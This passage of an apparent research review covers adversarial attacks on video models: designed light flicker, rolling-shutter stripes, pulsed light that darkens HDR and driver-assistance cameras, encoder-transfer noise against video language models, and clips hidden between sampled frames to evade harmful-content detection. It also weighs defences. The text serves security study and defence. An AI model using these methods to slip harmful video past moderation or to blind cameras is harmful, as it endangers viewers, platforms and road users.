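That is plausible for the perturbations made for a single video, but much less so for the universal ones. Pony and colleagues acknowledge that people can see the version they played through a real lamp. They suggest it could still work where nobody is watching, or where a viewer notices the flicker without suspecting an attack. They support their claims about visibility with example videos rather than viewer ratings.

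The most successful attack, which reached 100%, is the least practical because it needs a new calculation for every video and full access to the network. An attacker who doesn't know the video has to use flicker that people notice.

### An unknown starting frame

A designed pattern normally has to line up with the network's input. Suppose the flicker repeats a cycle of 90 offsets, and the network's 90-frame window begins at the thirty-seventh. The offsets are still in order, but a pattern designed for only one starting point may fail. Someone who controls a lamp in front of a live camera cannot know where each window begins.

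To find a pattern that worked from many starting points, Pony and colleagues shifted the flicker cycle by a random number of frames at each step of the calculation. The resulting flicker misled I3D on 83.1% of clips, compared with 93.0% for the version without shifts.

They then played this kind of flicker through a colour-changing light bulb while a camera filmed a person performing an action in the room. The camera recorded 25 frames per second, and I3D classified the latest 90 frames, or 3.6 seconds, twice a second. In one trial, they designed the flicker from an earlier recording of a similar scene, with the person in a different position and wearing different clothes. The network correctly classified the action as ironing until the flicker began, then switched to drawing after a short delay, because its window still contained frames from before the attack. The correct answer returned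 with a similar delay after the flicker stopped.

A second version used a universal pattern and needed no earlier recording. Pony and colleagues present example videos for both versions but report no success rate, so the trial shows that the effect can survive a real lamp and camera, but not how reliably.

### When a sampler skips frames

I3D and the 16-frame networks take consecutive frames as input, so these experiments do not show what happens when a video language model receives one frame per second or 16 frames sampled from a whole clip.

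A pattern that works from any starting frame may still fail when the sampler skips frames. In 30-frame-per-second video, a sampler that takes one frame per second repeatedly picks offsets 0, 30 and 60 from the 90-frame cycle. The model receives only those three slight tints in rotation and none of the rest of the designed sequence. The smoothness is also lost, because offsets that change gradually between neighbouring frames can differ a lot between frames a second apart.

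The shuffling test gives some reason to expect a weaker attack under sparse sampling. Shuffling preserved every offset but cut the share of misclassified clips from 93% to 42%, so the attack on I3D depended heavily on the order of the offsets, which sparse sampling also disrupts. A uniform tint is also an ordinary variation that probably appeared many times in a single-image encoder's training data.

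An attacker who knew which frames a sparse-sampling system used could still, in principle, optimise the flicker for only those frames. The attack would depend on the sampling rule staying fixed, as the 2017 attack on Google's labeller did.

### Attacks through a shared encoder

Later research has moved from small action recognisers to video language models, and from uniform flicker to noise that differs from pixel to pixel. In *From Pretrain to Pain*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) exploited the fact that many systems reuse a few openly available encoders, which lets an attacker study the encoder closely without ever querying the finished system.

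Their Transferable Video Attack changes each colour value by at most 8 steps on the scale of 0 to 255. The calculation has three goals, all defined by the vectors that the encoder produces for the frames:

- It increases the distance between the vectors of the original and altered video.
- It makes each altered frame harder to match with its own original than with other frames.
- It makes the vectors of neighbouring altered frames less similar, which disrupts continuity over time.

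The tests covered 24 tasks: one of locating actions in long videos, 20 from the MVBench collection and three from SEEDBench. On the first task, three detectors used the open VideoMAE encoder without modification, and the attack cut their precision scores from about 50% to less than 1%. Retraining the encoder for a particular job gave little protection. A fourth detector, AdaTAD, used a retrained copy, and its score fell from 53.2% to 4.1%.

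For the question-answering tasks, Lu and colleagues measured the share of correct answers that became wrong. Averaged over MVBench, this was 42.1% for Video-LLaVA and 52.8% for LLaVA-NeXT. The share varied greatly by task. For Video-LLaVA, it was 79.0% on questions about fine-grained actions but only 7.7% on those about navigation from a first-person view.

The researchers also used another open encoder, SigLIP, to attack two commercial models whose designs they could not inspect. They doubled the maximum change to 16 steps and tested action recognition, for which they had selected 100 videos. The attack changed 48.8% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's correct answers and 33.3% of GPT-5 mini's. They report no comparison with random noise of the same strength for these two models, so it is unclear how many answers would have changed anyway.

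The method's time-targeting part contributed little. In the tests on action detectors, removing that part raised the average precision score under attack from 1.23% to only 1.42%, while removing the frame-matching goal raised the score to 9.07%. An older general-purpose method also came close on LLaVA-NeXT, changing 51.5% of the model's correct answers on MVBench. Much of the weakness seems to lie in how the encoder represents individual frames rather than in how the model follows change.

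Such noise should survive sparse sampling better than uniform flicker does, because each frame carries its own misleading pattern, so any sampled frame contains part of the attack. The experiments support this only indirectly. Lu and colleagues ran each model with its usual preprocessing, but they do not report how many frames each model received or whether they altered the whole video or only the selected frames.

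### Stripes from a rolling shutter

All these digital perturbations are limited by the frame rate of a video file, but a lamp can flicker hundreds or thousands of times per second. That is far above the flicker fusion threshold, so a person in the room sees steady light. Many cameras still record the flicker because of how they read their sensors.

Most phone and other consumer cameras use a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of a picture one after another. If the first row starts at time t₀ and each row starts t_r seconds after the one above it, row y starts at

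t₀ + (y − 1)t_r

Each row collects light for the same exposure time, but over a slightly different period. If the lamp's brightness changes quickly, some rows receive more light than others, and the change over time appears in the picture as horizontal stripes.

In *Invisible Perturbations*, Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020) used a phone whose camera reads one row of pixels about every 10 microseconds, so a picture with 3,024 rows takes about 30 milliseconds to read. A lamp that flickers at 1,000 Hz completes about 30 cycles in that time and can leave about 30 pairs of light and dark bands in the picture.

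Exposure time acts as a low-pass filter because each row averages the light it receives. By the averaging formula, an exposure of 1/2000 of a second preserves 64% of a 1,000 Hz flicker, and one of 1/750 of a second preserves 21%. At 1/250 of a second, each row collects exactly four full cycles, so the stripes vanish.

The same trend held for more complex light patterns. Sayles and colleagues calculated coloured flicker to make ResNet-101, a single-image classifier, assign a particular wrong label. When they photographed a coffee mug from various angles and distances, the network labelled it "perfume" in 84% of 167 pictures at an exposure of 1/2000 of a second and in 72% of 194 pictures at 1/750. In a separate test of exposure times, the attack succeeded about 94% of the time at 1/750 or shorter and failed at exposures longer than 1/250. Under ordinary light, the network labelled the mug correctly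 every time.

The attacker can choose only some wrong labels because stripes limit the available patterns. Sayles and colleagues therefore first searched for labels that each object could easily be made to resemble. Even among these, the success rate in simulation ranged from 99% for a mug mistaken for perfume to 35% for a rifle mistaken for binoculars. The attack also weakened as the room's other light grew stronger relative to the lamp, and the researchers calculated different patterns for different exposures and levels of room light.

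These requirements can conflict. The lamp has to provide much of the light, which is easier in a dark room, but cameras on automatic settings often use longer exposures in the dark, which smooth the stripes away. Sayles and colleagues suggest a compromised smart bulb near a home camera or video doorbell as a realistic setting, since the attacker could learn the camera's specifications in advance.

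The experiments used still pictures, so the results do not show how a video language model would interpret the same mug. Sparse sampling would offer little protection, because every frame can contain stripes. But a large model trained on varied pictures might describe a mug under striped light correctly, and it would have more evidence from several frames at different angles than ResNet-101 had from one photograph.

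A person in the room sees steady light, but anyone who watches the recording sees the same stripes the model receives. The attack is therefore a concern for systems that act on live cameras without a person checking the picture. It would be a poor way to get material past a moderator who watches an uploaded video.

### Pulsed light and combined exposures

High-dynamic-range imaging is also vulnerable to rapidly flickering light. To show detail in both bright and dark areas, many cameras take several exposures of different lengths and combine them into one picture. This works if the lighting stays constant across the exposures.

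Pulsed light breaks that condition. One commercial sensor design uses exposures of about 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds. If a lamp gives a very short pulse every 10 milliseconds, the longest exposure collects five pulses, the middle one collects one or none, and the shortest usually collects none. The camera then tries to combine images that give inconsistent measurements of the scene's brightness.

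*Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, September 2026) describes how extra light can darken the resulting picture. If the camera uses the affected exposure, it overestimates the brightness of the scene and may compress the picture too strongly. If that exposure is completely white, the camera may discard it and rely on shorter exposures that are too dark. These explanations are based on standard methods of combining exposures, because outsiders cannot inspect the processing inside commercial cameras.

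A pulsed lamp shone at seven cameras from two metres away in a dimly lit room. Its pulses were not synchronised with the cameras. The comparison conditions were continuous light of matched brightness and flashes at random rates.

| Camera | Frames at least 50% darker | Frames at least 80% darker |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% / 25.1% | 50.0% / 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% / 33.5% | 33.7% / 33.5% |
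| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% / 19.7% | 0% / 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera, no combined exposures | 27.0% / 30.3% | 1.0% / 6.3% |
| Three other cameras | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

*The first figure in each pair is relative to continuous light, the second to random flashes.*

Of the other three cameras, two mostly produced brighter pictures than they did under continuous light. The third, an indoor security camera, kept roughly the same overall brightness but lost about half the contrast between a target and its background.

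The darkening figures need careful interpretation because both comparisons include light from a lamp. An exposure that falls between two pulses records the room without the lamp, so it looks much darker than a continuously lit picture even if the camera combines its exposures perfectly. On the Wyze camera, the median brightness was 9.0 under pulsed light, 68.2 under continuous light and 11.2 with no lamp, so most of the apparent darkening was a return to the level of the unlit room. Pulsed light also disturbed the HQ Camera, which was not combining exposures, so it can cause problems in other ways too.

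Timing did matter on the Wyze camera, though. Its automatic spotlight or infrared mode came on in all ten trials with pulsed light, but in none of the ten trials with continuous light or the ten with random flashes. The pulsed light made the camera respond as if the scene were dark, even though a lamp was shining straight at it.

The effect depended strongly on ambient light, distance and the lamp's direction. In simulations at four metres, the strongest lamp reduced the picture's brightness by 80% at night but changed it by only 3.5% in daylight. The effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres and when the lamp pointed away from the camera. In tests with the iPhone, even dim room light (27 lux) almost removed the large response measured in darkness.

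Domeke and colleagues also tested a comma 3X, a device that runs the driver-assistance software openpilot, in a parked car. Its screen showed a green path when the road was clear and a red one when an object was ahead, but neither when they placed the pulsed lamp three metres in front of the camera. In 23% of the frames analysed, the area around a traffic cone was at least 50% darker, and in the worst frame the cone's contrast with its background fell by 91%. The picture became brighter around a speed limit sign and a pedestrian, with glare from the lamp.

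The control for this trial was a switched-off lamp. A steady lamp at the same distance might also have blinded the camera, so the result does not isolate the effect of pulsing. Domeke and colleagues did not examine the software's internal decisions and do not claim that it failed to detect objects or would have steered wrongly.

This attack is also easier to notice than the rolling-shutter one. A person would probably see the fast pulses as steady light, but that light would come from a bright lamp aimed directly at a camera.

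### What finished frames no longer contain

Software cannot simply undo these effects in a finished picture. Each pixel has a single value for each colour, which combines how much light the surface reflects with how bright the lamp was while that row was exposed. A plain mug under flickering light and a mug with painted bands under steady light can therefore produce identical pictures. A program may guess that regular stripes come from a lamp and fill in a plausible surface, but it cannot confirm the guess from the picture alone.

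Additional frames help only if the stripes move. At 30 frames per second, a lamp flickering at 1,000 Hz completes 33⅓ cycles per frame, so the stripes shift by a third of a cycle each time. For a smooth wave, averaging three consecutive frames cancels them. At 990 Hz, the lamp completes exactly 33 cycles per frame, and the alias rule gives an apparent frequency of 0 Hz. The stripes then stay in the same place, so averaging any number of frames leaves them unchanged.

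Sampling frames from the video can make the stripes harder to recognise as an effect of the lighting. At one frame per second, the 1,000 Hz lamp completes a whole number of cycles between samples, so its stripes also appear fixed. The stripes move in the full video, which could have revealed their cause, but the sampled frames don't show that movement.

Combining exposures causes a similar loss, because the finished frame no longer shows which exposure received the extra light. If part of the frame is completely black or white, adjusting its brightness cannot recover the detail. A program could compare the exposures and reject the inconsistent one, but it would have to run inside the camera before they are combined, and commercial cameras do not normally give outside software access to that stage.

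## What filtering, denser sampling and other defences achieve

Software cannot repair a recorded frame that flickering light has spoiled, but developers control which frames a model receives and in what form. They can smooth the video before sampling it, take more frames, clean up the sampled frames, vary the sampling times, or run a lightweight check on every frame. These measures address different failures, and some make another failure worse.

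### What averaging would do to each kind of video

The results below on how temporal anti-aliasing affects the videos described so far are derived from the videos' construction rather than measured. They assume that a program averages the stored pixel values over a window around each sampled moment before it drops any frames.

| Video | Averaging window | Calculated result |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures A and B alternating on every frame | Any even number of frames | An equal blend of A and B |
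| One white frame in a black video at 30 frames per second | 8 seconds | 1/240 of the contrast, about one grey level in 256 |
| A four-second clip inserted in another video | 8 seconds | A ghost at half strength |
| Strips covering 19% of each frame | Long enough to show every strip equally often | The complete scene at 19% of its brightness |
| Noise moving in opposite directions | 1 second or more | Nearly uniform grey |
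| Moving noise beside static noise | About 1 second | A grey shape on a speckled background |

For the alternating video, the blend is a double exposure, much like the 50% opacity overlay that models usually failed to report. The model would get a poor view of both pictures instead of a clear view of one.

Averaging works better for colours. Averaging red and green frames gives a shade of yellow, which is also what people see when the two colours fuse. To match the shade people see, the program has to average light instead of stored values, which are not proportional to light. The stored values of black and white average to level 128, but on a standard display, the grey that gives off their average light is at about level 188.

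Averaging frames almost erases a single inserted one. On a still background, a difference of less than 120 levels vanishes when the program rounds to whole levels. This would help against an attacker who uses isolated frames to dominate a model's answer. In the 2017 attack on Google's labeller, the inserted picture filled one frame in fifty, so a two-second average would have reduced it to 2% of its contrast. However, averaging is useless for finding a harmful picture that lasts one frame. With eight seconds between samples, an ordinary sampler has a 1 in 240 chance of receiving that frame at full strength, while an averaging sampler always receives a trace too faint to recognise.

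About half the time, the four-second clip falls entirely within one eight-second window, and averaging leaves a half-strength ghost of it in one frame. Otherwise the clip straddles two windows and leaves a fainter ghost in each. Averaging therefore guarantees one or two faint images of the clip instead of a 50% chance of one clear frame, and any movement in the clip blurs them further. Models usually missed a half-strength overlay even when it was present in every frame, so they would probably miss a single ghost among sixteen frames.

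Averaging frames looks most promising for the strip videos made by Sethuraman and colleagues. Each strip is visible about 19% of the time, so averaging reduces white areas to about level 48, and multiplying the brightness by 5.3 restores them. The window should be short because the scene also moves. Averaging would also combine the pictures shown one quadrant at a time into complete pictures at a quarter of their original brightness, if the rest of each frame was black. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better with all four quadrants in one image than with the sequence, so there is some reason to expect averaging to help.

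Averaging frames removes the only cue that people use to read the words in SpookyBench, because the letters and their surroundings turn the same grey. Faint streaks remain, and because they break off at the top and bottom edges of the letters, a short average might preserve a weak trace of the word. In the benchmark's moving scenes, the background specks stay still, so the background keeps its full contrast while the moving region turns grey. This reveals the region's outline in the same scenes where drawing the boundaries of motion barely helped the models. However, a long averaging window smears the shape if it travels across the screen.

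Averaging would also weaken flicker perturbations, to the extent that their changes cancel within the averaging window. At 30 frames per second, a pattern that repeats every 90 frames becomes a constant tint when averaged over three seconds. Noise that is the same in every frame passes through unchanged, so an attacker who expected averaging could use that instead.

Averaging frames would also degrade ordinary videos. With a one-second window, a ball that crosses the screen in a second becomes a streak across the whole frame. If a film cuts every four seconds, a quarter of the averaged frames mix two shots. In the subset of Moment-Video that Liu and colleagues timed, the median event lasted 0.54 seconds, so a one-second average would show a typical event at about half its contrast, and an eight-second average would show it at 7%. Sending a sharp frame with each averaged one would avoid most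 of this damage but double the number of visual tokens.

### Measured effects of temporal filters

The low-pass filter that Jin and colleagues published in 2021 improved a network that finds actions in long recordings. On 213 test videos containing 20 types of action, the network's precision score rose from 41.9% with simple averaging of the features to 49.9% with the learned filter. An action counts as found if the predicted and true time spans overlap by at least half of the total time they cover. The filter's exact shape mattered little, since a filter with a different shape reached 49.5%.

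Simple averaging is a low-pass filter, so the eight-point gain over it does not show how much filtering helps compared with no filtering. Some of the gain may come from letting the network adjust the filter to each action. The gains were smaller when Jin and colleagues added the filter to two existing systems, whose scores rose from 44.4% to 46.0% and from 40.2% to 42.7%. Under a stricter rule that required 70% overlap, one system did not improve and the other lost 0.6 points.

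A later method smooths the position code that marks when each frame occurred. The code consists of waves, and *PAS* describes how this makes the attention a model gives to a frame rise and fall with small differences in timing. A key frame can therefore receive too little weight because of when it was sampled. The method shifts the code by half a time step in half of the model's attention heads, the parallel units that determine how much each token influences the others. When the model combines the heads, these fluctuations partly cancel.

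This improved Qwen2.5-VL-7B on all nine benchmarks, without retraining and with almost no loss of speed. On the eight benchmarks scored in per cent, the gains ranged from 0.4 points on EgoSchema, a set of long first-person videos, to 3.3 points on Kinetics-700, a set of action videos. The improvement was largest with few frames and disappeared with dense sampling.

Both methods are designed to improve accuracy on ordinary video, and neither filters the picture. *PAS* can help a model use a frame it has received, but it cannot recover a skipped frame or remove a false pattern that sampling has created. These gains therefore give little indication of how well pixel averaging would work against an attack.

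### More frames per second

Denser sampling is the simplest remedy for omission, and some models benefit from it considerably. Liu and colleagues compared four models on the 1,000 Moment-Video questions about brief events:

| Model | 1 frame per second | 5 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 38.3% | 36.3% | 36.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 36.2% | 37.0% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 24.1% | 24.8% | 25.3% | 25.7% |
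| Qwen3.5-397B | 22.8% | 26.4% | 25.6% | 27.1% |

The two Gemini models gained about ten points, most of it by 5 frames per second. This fits the length of the events, since frames at that rate are 0.2 seconds apart and an event of median length already appears in two or three of them. The Qwen models gained much less, and all four models remained far below the 84% that people scored on a sample of the questions.

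The frame cap rose along with the rate for some models, so Liu and colleagues also looked at short videos that stayed within the cap at both 1 and 8 frames per second. GPT-5.4 improved by 14.7 points, Qwen3.6-27B by 7.5 and Gemma-4-31B by 6. Qwen3.5-27B hardly changed, and InternVL3.5-30B lost 2.5 points.

To find out how many errors came from missing evidence, two reviewers judged whether the sampled frames for 300 questions contained enough information to answer them. The check covered GPT-5.4 and four open models, but not Gemini.

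| Model | Questions with enough evidence, at 1 and 8 frames per second | Accuracy on those questions at 8 | Accuracy on all 300, at 1 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65, 253 | 35.6% | 22.3%, 32.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 69, 291 | 31.6% | 24.7%, 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 69, 291 | 27.8% | 26.0%, 27.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 69, 278 | 25.5% | 20.3%, 25.3% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 69, 278 | 21.2% | 22.0%, 20.7% |

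Denser sampling nearly eliminated omission in this subset, yet the models still got about two thirds to four fifths of the questions wrong when the frames contained the evidence. InternVL3.5-30B did no better on these questions than the 20.5% it scored on questions for which it had received none of the needed evidence at one frame per second. The reviewers could see the correct answer, which may have made the evidence look clearer than it was. But in a smaller test, Liu and colleagues gave three open models every frame of the video, and the models still answered only 5, 9 and 13 of 43 questions correctly.

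The Gemini gains may also not carry over to long uploads. Half of the Moment-Video clips last about eight seconds or less. Even at 8 frames per second, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 41% on clips of 5 to 10 seconds to 5% on clips over three minutes, although only 21 clips were that long.

Other studies found that extra frames helped little or reduced performance. *Accuracy Without Grounding* (Lee, 2026) measured how much the video contributes by comparing models' accuracy on real videos with their accuracy on a black screen. On 100 questions about temporal reasoning, this contribution showed no common trend across eight Qwen models as sampling rose from 0.5 to 2 frames per second. It rose from 22.6 to 28.6 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and fell from 27 to 21 for the 72B version, but with so few questions, changes of this size could easily be due to chance. In a further test of five models,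 the contribution stayed flat from 8 to 24 frames per second.

Lee concludes that sparse sampling does not explain the models' weak results on these questions. That is reasonable for this benchmark, but its questions were not chosen to depend on brief events. Benchmarks also differ in how much frame order matters. In Lee's tests of sixteen models, restoring the correct order to shuffled frames added at most 7.8 points, and usually less than 3.5. On Moment-Video, shuffling cut Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on counting questions from 21.4% to 11.0%. Extra frames seem most useful when the answer depends on a short event and the model can use the frames' order.

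Too many frames can also make a model less accurate. Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, found that accuracy at first rose with the number of frames, then declined. They attribute the decline to relevant details being lost among redundant frames. But sparse sampling can miss relevant facial expressions, some of which last only a quarter to half a second. They improved results by having a model describe the skipped frames in words and supplying these descriptions along with a few frames.

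### What denser sampling costs

The number of visual tokens grows in proportion to the frame rate. At the 258 tokens per frame in Google's video guide, the frames of a ten-minute video take about 155,000 tokens at one frame per second, 774,000 at five and 2.5 million at sixteen. About 13 minutes of video at five frames per second could therefore fit in a million-token context window, not counting sound.

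Lowering the resolution offsets much of the extra token use. At 66 tokens per frame, five frames per second take 330 tokens, 28% more than a single high-resolution frame. But lower resolution loses small details, such as the contents of a corner inset. A developer with a fixed number of tokens may therefore have to choose between reducing omission and reducing suppression.

### Cleaning the sampled frames

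Many established defences try to remove an attacker's changes from a frame before a model processes it. Zhu and colleagues tested eleven of them. Some redraw the frame using what they have learned about clean images, while others compress it, remove noise, resize it at random, or look for a suspicious patch and suppress it. All eleven act after frames are sampled, so none can restore a skipped frame.

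The tests covered five open models, three kinds of harm and five attacks: frame replacement, the corner inset, the transparent overlay, and attacks on two prompt-guided samplers. Each of the 825 combinations used 100 videos whose harmful content the model had already missed, so the detection rate without a defence was zero by design.

Even with a defence, most detection rates were below 10%. Detection averaged 4.9% for frame replacement and the attacks on samplers, and 3.0% for the inset and overlay attacks, even though these put harmful material in every frame. The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of defence. LLaVA-Video-32B and VideoLLaMA3 averaged about 8%, two other models about 2%, and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B only 0.1%.

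The best results were mostly for pornography. With a defence called PAD, which removes suspicious patches, LLaVA-Video-32B detected 42% of the pornographic insets but only 4% of those showing crime and 5% of those showing violence. Some of the newly detected cases may be due to chance, because altering the frames in any way can change a borderline answer. The detection rates also don't count false alarms on harmless videos.

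Zhu and colleagues checked whether the defences made the harmful content easier to recognise. They used an image encoder to measure how closely the frames matched descriptions of the harm, before and after each defence. The match almost never improved, and the largest increase was 1.3%. Several defences weakened it considerably. The lack of improvement is unsurprising, since the harmful clip is ordinary footage with no adversarial noise to remove.

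VideoPure, the only tested defence designed for video, did no better than the image defences, with an average detection rate of 3.4% compared with 4.2%. It estimates movement between neighbouring frames, but 32 frames from a two-minute video are about four seconds apart, so the estimates do not correspond to real motion. An averaging filter would have the same problem if it ran after sampling.

Reducing token compression worked better. Zhu and colleagues repeated the inset and overlay tests with two of the defences and reduced or switched off each model's compression. The average detection rate rose from 4.8% to 11.0%. VideoLLaMA3 gained 28 percentage points on pornography but lost 4 on violence. LLaVA-Video-32B gained 17 points on crime and nearly 15 on pornography. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, which had detected almost nothing, gained between 6 and 7 points on both crime and pornography. LLaVA-Video-7B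 and ShareGPT4Video gained about 4 points at most.

Compression therefore discards some of the evidence, but the models still missed 89% of these videos without it. The test may understate the benefit of removing compression, because one of the two defences, DiffPure, had weakened the harmful content. Removing compression also requires more computation. In the LLaVA models, compression merges each two-by-two block of tokens into one, so without it every frame takes four times as many tokens.

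### Random sampling times

An attacker who knows exactly which moments a system samples can always place a short clip between them. If the system samples at random times, the attacker can no longer be sure the clip will be missed, but the system is no more likely to catch a clip that was placed at random.

Suppose a system takes 15 frames from a two-minute video, one for every eight seconds, and the video contains a four-second clip. The following results are calculations:

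| Sampling times | Chance of missing a randomly placed clip | Chance if the attacker knows the method | Video alternating between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, eight seconds apart | About 50% | 100% | Only one picture |
| Eight seconds apart, random start | 50% | 50% | Only one picture, determined by chance |
| One random moment in each eight-second slot | 52% | 56% | Almost always both |
| 15 independent random moments | 60% | 60% | Almost always both |

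A random start stops an attacker from hiding the clip reliably, but it leaves the stride unchanged, so the alternating video still looks like a still picture. Sampling at completely independent times solves this but leaves longer stretches uncovered. Choosing one random moment in each slot is a good compromise. All 15 frames would then show the same picture only about once in 16,000 viewings.

Repeated viewings make a larger difference. A system that samples at fixed times will miss the clip on every viewing if it misses it once. If each viewing starts at a new random point, the chance of missing the clip every time is 25% after two viewings, 3% after five and 0.1% after ten. A single inserted frame is still hard to find, and the system would need about 166 viewings to have an even chance of sampling it.

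For one planned check, denser, evenly spaced frames use the same tokens more efficiently than random timing. Thirty frames taken four seconds apart always include part of a four-second clip, whereas two randomly timed viewings of 15 frames miss it a quarter of the time. Random timing is more useful when a video is checked repeatedly anyway, for instance when many people ask a model about it.

The model may also fail to report a clip that the sampler catches. If the sampler catches the clip half the time and the model then fails to report it 86% of the time, as in the earlier example, each viewing has a 7% chance of producing a report. Ten viewings would raise this to 52% if the errors were independent, but they probably are not, because the same model may misread the same clip for the same reason. Repeated viewings also increase false alarms. A system that wrongly flags 1% of harmless videos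 in one viewing would flag nearly 10% after ten independent ones.

### Scene changes and checks on every frame

A program that compares neighbouring frames can find cuts without a language model. If the sampler then takes at least one frame from each shot, it cannot completely miss a four-second replacement clip, because the clip begins and ends with a cut. The 2017 tests of Google's service give this idea some support, because the service's shot detector registered inserted frames that its labeller had skipped.

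Sampling one frame per shot offers no protection against an inset or overlay that runs through the whole video and produces no cuts. An attacker could also add so many cuts that there are more shots than the frame budget allows. One frame per shot may also be too few, since models usually failed when they received a single harmful frame among many. Taking several frames would be better for any short shot that differs sharply from the shots around it.

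The same comparison can reveal unnatural patterns even when the program cannot identify what the frames show. In a video that alternates between two still pictures, neighbouring frames differ greatly but frames two apart are identical. With moving noise, much of the picture changes on every frame. Ordinary strobe lights and fast editing can also produce large changes, so it is better to use these signs to trigger a closer look than to block a video.

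A small image classifier could check every frame and pass suspicious moments to a video language model at a higher frame rate. This would address omission directly. It may also help with suppression, because in tests by Cao and colleagues, a classifier that used only a model's visual encoder identified harmful videos more accurately than the full model. But for a two-minute video at 30 frames per second, the classifier would have to analyse all 3,600 frames, 225 times as many as a 16-frame sampler selects, so it would need to use much less computation per frame.

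A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless frame in a thousand would flag an average of 3.6 frames in a harmless two-minute video at 30 frames per second. If the errors were independent, 97% of such videos would contain at least one. Neighbouring frames look alike, so errors cluster and fewer videos would be affected. Requiring half a second of consecutive flags would remove many isolated errors and still leave plenty of evidence from a four-second clip, which has 120 frames, but it would also miss a picture that appears for only one frame.

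Frame-by-frame screening works best for content that a person could recognise from a still, such as most pornography. It works less well for a theft or a fight that looks harmless in any one frame, and it cannot detect a word that is visible only in the movement of noise. A check for those videos has to combine information from several frames before it classifies anything.

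## Whether missing temporal filtering is a security weakness

Video language models miss things that people see, and neither filtering nor denser sampling fully corrects this. This perceptual limitation is a security weakness only if someone can exploit it to cause harm.

### What counts as a security weakness

The US standards agency NIST's (2025) taxonomy of adversarial machine learning covers attacks and excludes flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause failures without an attacker. It defines an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a system "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce answers that serve the attacker. One way to cause this is an evasion attack, in which the attacker alters an input to a model already in use so that the model misclassifies it, often while people still recognise what it shows.

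The same failure can therefore be a limitation or a security weakness, depending on whether someone exploits it. A model that misses a half-second foul in a football match has reached the limit of its ability. An uploader who uses that limit to get a prohibited clip past an automated check is carrying out an evasion attack.

An evasion attack normally makes a model fail on something it would otherwise get right. In the usual example, a classifier labels a picture correctly until an attacker changes some of its pixels. The equivalent for a hidden clip is a model that recognises the clip on its own but not inside a longer video. If the model hasn't been tested on the clip alone, its failure to report a theft shown in the clip may show only that it is bad at recognising thefts.

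NIST lists evasion as an attack on predictive AI, which sorts inputs into categories, but not on generative AI. A video language model is generative, but it does a predictive task when it answers whether a video contains violence. A false "no" fits the definition of evasion well, but a summary that omits four seconds of violence fits it less well because every summary omits something.

MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues security flaws, has a category for this kind of problem. MITRE D3FEND's *CWE-1039* covers products that automatically recognise images, sound or other complex data but do not properly handle inputs "modified or constructed" to make the products detect the wrong thing. The word "constructed" matters because an inserted clip is ordinary footage without adversarial noise. The longer description in CVEFeed's *CWE-1039* (2018) concerns classifications used in security-critical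 decisions.

A weakness in this sense is a general type of flaw, while a vulnerability is a flaw in a particular product. MITRE's *CWE-1039* warns that the category applies to real vulnerabilities only in limited situations and after careful review. GCVE's *CWE-1039*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists only six vulnerabilities. The most recent, from April 2025, is a way to deceive Windows Hello, Microsoft's system for signing in to a computer by face or fingerprint. A recognition error there can lead directly to harm, because whoever deceives the system may get into the computer.

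Google (2023) drew a similar line when it set out which AI flaws it would pay outside researchers to report. A misclassification qualifies if an attacker can reliably trigger it in a security control and gain something by it. Google excludes wrong answers that have no convincing attack scenario and no feasible path to harm. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* contain the same test. Such rules reflect what a company wants to pay for, so they can't be used to determine what is dangerous. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google's newer program excludes prompt injections, in which hidden instructions redirect a model, although security researchers take them seriously.

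### The argument in five premises

The case for calling missing temporal filtering a security weakness can be set out as follows:

1. Deployed systems examine only a sparse selection of a video's frames.
2. An attacker can make a video that people and the model understand differently.
3. The difference arises because the system does not smooth the video over time before it drops frames. The frame budget, token compression and weak integration across frames are not the main cause.
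4. Someone relies on the model's answer instead of watching the video.
5. No other check catches the content.

For an attack to cause harm, the model's interpretation of the video has to differ from people's, someone has to rely on the model, and the other checks have to fail. Sparse sampling and the lack of temporal smoothing are proposed explanations of how the attack works, but a system could be insecure even if both were wrong.

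### How sparse the sampling is

Products that document their sampling examine few frames. Gemini takes one frame per second by default, and many open models take 8 to 32 frames from a whole video.

Whether that is sparse enough to help an attacker depends on how long the hidden material lasts. Cao and colleagues require harmful clips to last more than a second, so none can fall entirely between frames taken once a second.

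The premise is much stronger for long videos under a frame cap. A system that takes at most 64 frames from an hour of video has a 93% chance of missing a randomly placed four-second clip. Cao and colleagues expect models built for long videos to have the same weakness, but they did not test any.

The attacker may also need to know how the system samples frames. Zhu and colleagues generally assume that the attacker knows how many frames are sampled, except in attacks that put harmful material in every frame. Attackers can often find this information in published defaults, or may be able to infer it by submitting many test videos, as happened with Google's labeller in 2017. It is uncertain whether the assumption holds for the automated checks on large video platforms, because the platforms disclose little about which frames their classifiers examine.

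### Whether people and models really disagree

The experiments leave little doubt that people and models can understand the same video differently. But the tests that compared the two used only harmless content (hidden words, cut-up scenes and moving dots), while those with violence, crime and pornography measured only the models. This gap matters most for small insets and transparent overlays, which may hide the content from people too.

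Models that had missed every brief pornographic clip recognised most of them when a relevance-based sampler supplied more frames. An inability to understand the clips is therefore a poor explanation for these misses. The insertion hid the content from the models, as an evasion attack requires. The models may never have understood some of the crime clips, however, in which case nothing was hidden from them.

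### Whether anti-aliasing is what is missing

The evidence is weakest for the claim that missing temporal filtering causes the failures. In most of the attacks on video language models, the model still fails after the sampler has selected frames containing the harmful material.

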